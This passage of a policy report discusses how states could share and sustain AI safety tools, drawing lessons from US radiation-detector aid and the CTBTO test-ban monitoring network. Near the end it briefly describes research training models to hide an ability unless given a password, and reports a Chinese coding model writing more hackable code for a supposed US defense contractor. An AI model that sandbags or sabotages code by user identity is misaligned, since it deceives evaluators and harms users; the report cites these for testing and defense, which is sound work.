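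An exemption for AI safety tools could likewise list what each tool does. It could cover programs that sign messages or check signatures, detectors, and tests in which an AI agent uses only fake tools. It would exclude working attack code, model weights other than a detector's, controlled biological or nuclear information, and elicitation methods. Senders could report each transfer within a month, so that BIS could block a recipient that misused a tool. The hardest cases would still need a license, and a few experienced reviewers could handle them faster than they can now.

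Listed Chinese organizations are the hardest recipients to include. Leaving them out would protect against diversion to the Chinese military but would exclude some of the developers whose models most need testing. A reasonable compromise would let them receive the listed signing tools and tests that use fake tools, since these reveal little. Unpublished detectors would still need a license because a forger could practice against them.

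BIS could also approve some transfers before a crisis without writing an exemption. Its licenses usually last four years and can cover repeated shipments to a named recipient. A laboratory could get a license for a detector and its future updates while relations were calm, then send a new version within hours if fighting began.

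## Getting the tools used and checking that they work

Once a tool is licensed, the recipient still has to use it. The closest record of what happens after delivery comes from the radiation detectors that the United States has given other countries since 1994 to catch smuggled nuclear material. Recipients have ranged from the Netherlands to Afghanistan. Like AI safety tools, the detectors protect the giver as well as the recipient, but only if local officials act on what they find.

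### Radiation detectors at foreign borders

*Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, counted 36 recipient countries and about $178 million in spending by the end of the 2005 budget year. The Energy, Defense and State departments ran seven programs. The main device was a portal monitor, a fixed detector that vehicles drive past. When it gave an alarm, a guard would look for the source with a handheld detector.

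At one crossing in Georgia, the auditors watched guards use a handheld detector that nobody had recalibrated since 1997, although its maker called for yearly recalibration. No American agency had taken responsibility for maintaining about 1,000 handheld detectors that the State Department had given away. At many sites with older portal monitors, faults went unrepaired for months. Some of those monitors detected only gamma rays, so a smuggler could hide plutonium from them behind lead. The gamma-only monitors cost about $5,000 each, while monitors that also detected neutrons cost $28,000 to $55,000.

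Another worry was that poorly paid guards might take bribes to turn off monitors or ignore alarms. The Energy and Defense departments responded by linking border posts to national command centers, so that senior officials would also see each alarm. Officials who run an AI detector could be similarly tempted to hide results that would embarrass them. Sending every result to two offices that report to different ministers would make that harder.

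The American agencies also duplicated each other's work. Seventeen countries had received handheld detectors from more than one agency, and nobody had a complete list of the equipment. The State Department's advisers abroad were supposed to keep track of it, but five of the nine GAO interviewed did not know that. GAO reviewed 23 American nuclear security programs in 2023 and still found some doing similar work in the same countries. A state that gets AI tools from several governments and companies could easily end up with duplicates and no complete list of what it has. A shared list of each tool, its version, its last update and the person responsible for it would cost almost nothing.

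A later program to put detectors in foreign seaports had spent about $850 million by the end of 2011, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012). At one port the monitors raised about 200 alarms a day, and officers examined only two or three of those containers with more precise equipment. Bananas, ceramic tiles and fertilizer are slightly radioactive, so officers usually compared the alarm with the shipping papers and let the container go if they matched, even though a smuggler can falsify the papers. An analyst would make a similar mistake by dismissing a detector's alarm about a video because the video had a plausible caption.

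In one Caribbean country, alarms sometimes went off for several hours to a week before anyone responded. American customs officials working in the next room eventually got annoyed and called the local customs office. Panama's four equipped ports scanned less than 1% of their containers, and terminal operators at two of them saw no economic benefit in scanning more. All four still counted as successes because the program's main measure was the number of ports with equipment. That number also included Southampton in Britain, where the program had shut down its operation two years earlier.

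Even so, the detectors caught smugglers. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2016) describes one country with 21 smuggling cases in ten years, many of which officers credited to American equipment and training. The cases led to more than 50 convictions, and one involved weapons-grade uranium. The Dutch government liked the detectors enough to replace four American monitors in Rotterdam with more than 40 of its own. So the equipment could work well where officials had their own reasons to use it.

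Handing over the upkeep was harder than planned. The Americans meant to pay for maintenance at each site for three to five years. In its 2013 budget request, the program expected to finish handing over responsibility by 2017, but three requests later the date had moved to 2023.

### A network that sends every member the same data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has not taken effect because several countries that must ratify it have not. Its preparatory organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of the monitoring network anyway. By the end of 2025, 301 of 321 planned stations were in place, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations pick up tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. More than 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in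 October 2006.

The CTBTO offers its raw data and analysis to all 187 signatories, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the analysis can check the raw data. AI testers could copy this by sending partners the full record of what a model did along with its score.

Access to data is of little use to a country with nobody to analyze it. In 2022 the CTBTO began a campaign to help every signatory set up a national data center, an office that analyzes the signals and advises the government. Since then, 17 states have set up or revived a center, 13 have opened or reactivated secure accounts, and 19 have received computer equipment. In 2025 Somalia and Latvia set up centers, and technicians installed equipment in Yemen, Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia and Solomon Islands. The organization held 24 training events for more than 500 people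 that year. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a 2024 course in Vienna where staff from Bolivia, Myanmar, Ukraine and Yemen trained together in analyzing the signals. The centers get free software that runs on their own computers.

The data also have everyday uses. Twenty-two states have signed agreements to use them for tsunami warnings, and 60 researchers in 13 countries have access through research contracts. Such uses give national centers work in the years between nuclear tests. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023* reports that Belgium's center investigated three unusual events that year, including a trace of radioactive iodine on St. Helena. A team that checked only for fakes that could start a nuclear war would also be idle most of the time, but it would stay in practice if it handled election fakes and phone scams as well.

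#### Practicing on false alarms

National centers came up with the idea of a yearly exercise at a meeting in Kyiv in 2006. For the 2008 exercise, organizers picked 19 areas that included nuclear test sites and earthquake zones. According to CTBTO's *NDC Preparedness Exercise starts* (2008), the exercise would begin with the first tremor of magnitude 3.8 to 4.8 in any of these areas from October 20 onward. That range is typical of a small or medium nuclear explosion. During a rehearsal, 33 such tremors had occurred in 110 days, or about one every three days. The centers therefore knew the exercise would start soon, but not where or exactly when.

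Ross, Gestermann and colleagues (2020), in *The National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise NPE 2019*, describe a scenario closer to the problem of a forged or misleading message. A fictional country announced a reactor accident, and participants received simulated radiation readings. They had to work out whether the readings fit the announcement and look for tremors in the area the radiation might have come from. A government checking an AI incident report would similarly have to judge whether the evidence supports the other side's innocent explanation.

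The centers also judge the organization that supplies them. At a 2026 workshop, the CTBTO presented the first results of that year's exercise and asked the centers for feedback on its data and support. Experts from six countries, including Bolivia and Mauritania, evaluated a large 2024 trial of the Vienna data center. Recipients of AI tools could review their suppliers in the same way, and would probably notice problems with language or poor internet connections that the developers had missed.

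#### Cost and politics

The organization had cost about $3.1 billion by mid-2025, according to CTBTO (2025), and about 80% of that went to verification. Some of its upkeep problems resemble those of the border detectors. The treaty requires host countries to pay for running one group of secondary seismic stations, and poorer hosts have struggled to do so. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, so some of the states where a false alarm would be most dangerous remain outside the network.

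But it has survived political disputes that cut off American aid. In December 2014 Russia ended most nuclear security cooperation with the United States. About 45% of the American program's 575 detector sites, or roughly 260, were in Russia, and the Americans no longer knew whether any of them worked. Russia had taken over the upkeep by then, so many of the detectors may have kept running.

Russia also revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, but it remains a signatory, as CTBTO head Robert Floyd emphasized in The Astana Times' *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*. In 2025, station operators in Russia still attended a CTBTO training program in the Russian city of Dubna. A shared organization gives a government a way to stay involved while on bad terms with the largest donor.

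### What a recipient needs

A recipient of AI tools first needs a named official who can act on the results, for example by calling another government or delaying a model's release. The responsibility should be tied to a post with a deputy, since the official can be replaced. GAO's auditors interviewed the head of a law enforcement agency in one country and learned the next day that he had been replaced.

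It also needs enough staff. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people working 40-hour weeks. A small state could instead keep someone on call at night or share a night desk with its neighbors. Some staff have to speak the local languages and collect genuine recordings in them.

Updates and running costs matter more than the price of the tool. If the software is free, the computers cost $50,000, and staff, training and updates cost $150,000 a year, the total over five years is $800,000. A donor that pays only for the computers would cover about 6% of that. Before accepting the tool, the recipient should know who will pay in the second year.

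The border detector program eventually set conditions for handing over responsibility. A country needs its own qualified instructors, a system for managing spare parts, a way to pay for upkeep and a plan for responding to alarms. The recipient of an AI detector could similarly show that it can install an update and train a new analyst without foreign help.

Losses at each stage of detection and response compound. Suppose a detector runs 90% of the time and catches 90% of fakes when it runs. Staff review 80% of its alarms, and 70% of their findings reach someone with authority in time. The system then stops only about 45% of fakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). A better detector that catches 99% would raise this to 50%. Keeping the old detector but getting 95% of findings to someone with authority in time would raise it to 62%.

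### Expertise without authority

Even the two leading AI powers have trouble with that last step. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where expertise in testing AI models and the authority to make decisions about them often belong to different people.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing center has the most experience with advanced models but cannot block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The NSA has much more power, but its expertise is in hacking and intelligence, which cover only part of the problem. China has several powerful ministries and a network of technical institutes, but no body with clear authority to judge the risks of advanced models.

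The Asia Society argues that this gap can stop cooperation even when leaders want it. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it was led mostly by diplomats and security officials without technical teams to support them. The talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Distrust between the governments surely mattered too.

One part of the American government, the National Nuclear Security Administration, does have both testing skill and security responsibilities. It runs the border detector program, and since April 2024 it has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. Its experience would be useful in talks about keeping nuclear weapon knowledge from third parties, an aim Washington and Beijing share.

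A state that shares an evaluation can ask the recipient to decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. For example, if a model gives useful help with a pathogen, the head of the testing team might have to tell a particular minister within a day, and the minister might have a week to decide whether to restrict the model. This could be easier in a small government, where the two may already know each other.

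### Depending on a foreign supplier

A supplier can let a recipient down by withdrawing support, even without the kind of hidden kill switch that Pakistan feared in American nuclear locks. The United States gave Belarus 38 portal monitors and almost 200 handheld detectors, but its restrictions on aid to Belarus later barred it from maintaining them. In 2012 the White House proposed cutting the seaport program's budget by about 85%. The program suspended talks with 17 countries and canceled planned equipment in five others, and its officials warned that partners would trust it less.

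Foreign users can lose access to AI services quickly. The American order of June 2026 that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models took effect within hours. The Asia Society suggests that the order may have pushed foreign companies and governments to look at Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot cut off.

American companies that use Chinese open-weight models also depend on a foreign supplier. They have a reason to worry, because Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more hackable code in a test when the user was supposedly an American defense contractor.

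This resembles Pakistan's fear, except that the United States is the dependent side and the danger is somewhat different. China cannot turn off a model that an American company has downloaded, but the model may have flaws the company has not found, and the company could still depend on a Chinese developer for the next version. By contrast, the supplier of a hosted American model keeps it up to date but can withdraw it overnight.

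A recipient can limit both dangers by keeping a local copy that works without the internet and a second tool from an unrelated supplier. It could also turn off the main tool for a day each year to see whether its staff can manage without it. These precautions cost money, and a poor state may reasonably decide that a tool it could lose is better than none.

China found another solution in the seaport program. It agreed to scan exports at one port, but required the United States to buy Chinese detectors and did not share the scanning data. The United States spent up to $180,000 testing the reliability of the Chinese equipment. For AI, a suspicious government could build its own detector and accept only a set of test clips from abroad. The giving state would learn less about how the detector performed in use, but the recipient would be more likely to trust it.

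### Measuring success

The number of deliveries shows how active a program has been, but not whether it works. White House budget officials cited the seaport program's lack of useful measures as one reason for cutting it. The border program was still reporting numbers of sites and vehicles in 2016, although it had better measures for internal use. A 2025 GAO report lists a separate metric for assessing efforts against nuclear smuggling.

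A planted test gives much better evidence. beSpacific's *GAO Issues Series of Reports on Critical Border Security Safety Issues* describes an undercover test in which GAO investigators smuggled radioactive material across two American borders. The portal monitors detected it, but the investigators showed forged licenses and the inspectors let them in. The weak point was a document that the inspectors could not authenticate, which a count of working monitors would not have revealed. GAO recommended in 2006 that inspectors get a way to check licenses with the agency that issues them.

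For an AI detector, an outside team could mix 20 new fakes with 80 genuine clips every three months and send them through the usual channels without warning. The clips should be in local languages and in the poor quality that people see on social media. The team would record four things:

- How many of the fakes the staff caught.
- How many genuine clips they wrongly called fake.
- How long a correct verdict took to reach the official in charge.
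- How many clips they could not settle.

The time limit should match the time the government would have to make a decision in a real crisis. An answer of "we cannot tell yet" should count as better than a confident wrong answer.

One round of tests is too small to give a precise detection rate. If the staff catch 18 of 20 fakes, their true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. After four rounds with 72 caught out of 80, the range narrows to about 81% to 95%. A year later, the testers should use both new fakes and some of the old ones. If the staff still catch the old fakes but miss the new ones, the detector probably needs an update. If they miss both, they may have lost trained people or stopped using the detector.

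Planted fakes are risky because someone may mistake a test for a real attack, as happened in the American false alarm of 1979. The tests should use harmless subjects and should not be run during a crisis. A senior official should know about each one and be able to stop it.

Each tool can fail in ways that a delivery count would miss.

| Tool | What a donor might count | What failure looks like | A test that would reveal it |
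|---|---|---|---|
| Signed crisis messages | Devices delivered | Officials use ordinary phones in an emergency, or act on a message that failed its check | Send a genuine message, an altered one and one signed with a canceled key |
| Detector | Computers that have it installed | Nobody reviews its alarms, or it misses the latest fakes | Mix new fakes with genuine local clips |
| Evaluation | Tests completed | Testers miss a dangerous ability, or find it and nobody acts | Supply a model with a known hidden ability and see who hears about it |

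The last test is possible because developers can train a model to hide an ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform poorly on a task unless the prompt included a password. A donor could use this method to hide a harmless skill, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle, and see whether the recipient's testers could get the model to use it without the password.

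#### Why a quiet decade proves little

When disasters are rare, their absence is only weak evidence that the tools work, though governments will be tempted to cite it. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 2% without a tool and 1% with it. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82% if the tool does nothing (0.98¹⁰) and 90% if it works (0.99¹⁰). Someone who began with even odds that the tool worked should be only about 53% confident after ten years without a disaster. Reaching 95% would take about 290 such years.

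Counts of what a tool catches are also hard to interpret. Thirteen countries with radiation detectors at their seaports reported about 155 finds of radioactive material, but some were contaminated scrap metal or medical waste, not terrorist shipments. More finds could mean better detection or more smuggling. The detectors may also have deterred some smugglers from trying, an effect that the National Academy of Sciences has called largely "unknowable and unmeasurable."

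Near misses are more common than disasters, so they are easier to learn from. A government could record how far each false report got before somebody caught it. In the Chinese cargo ship case, aircraft had already taken off. Stopping the next false report at the first analyst would be a measurable improvement.
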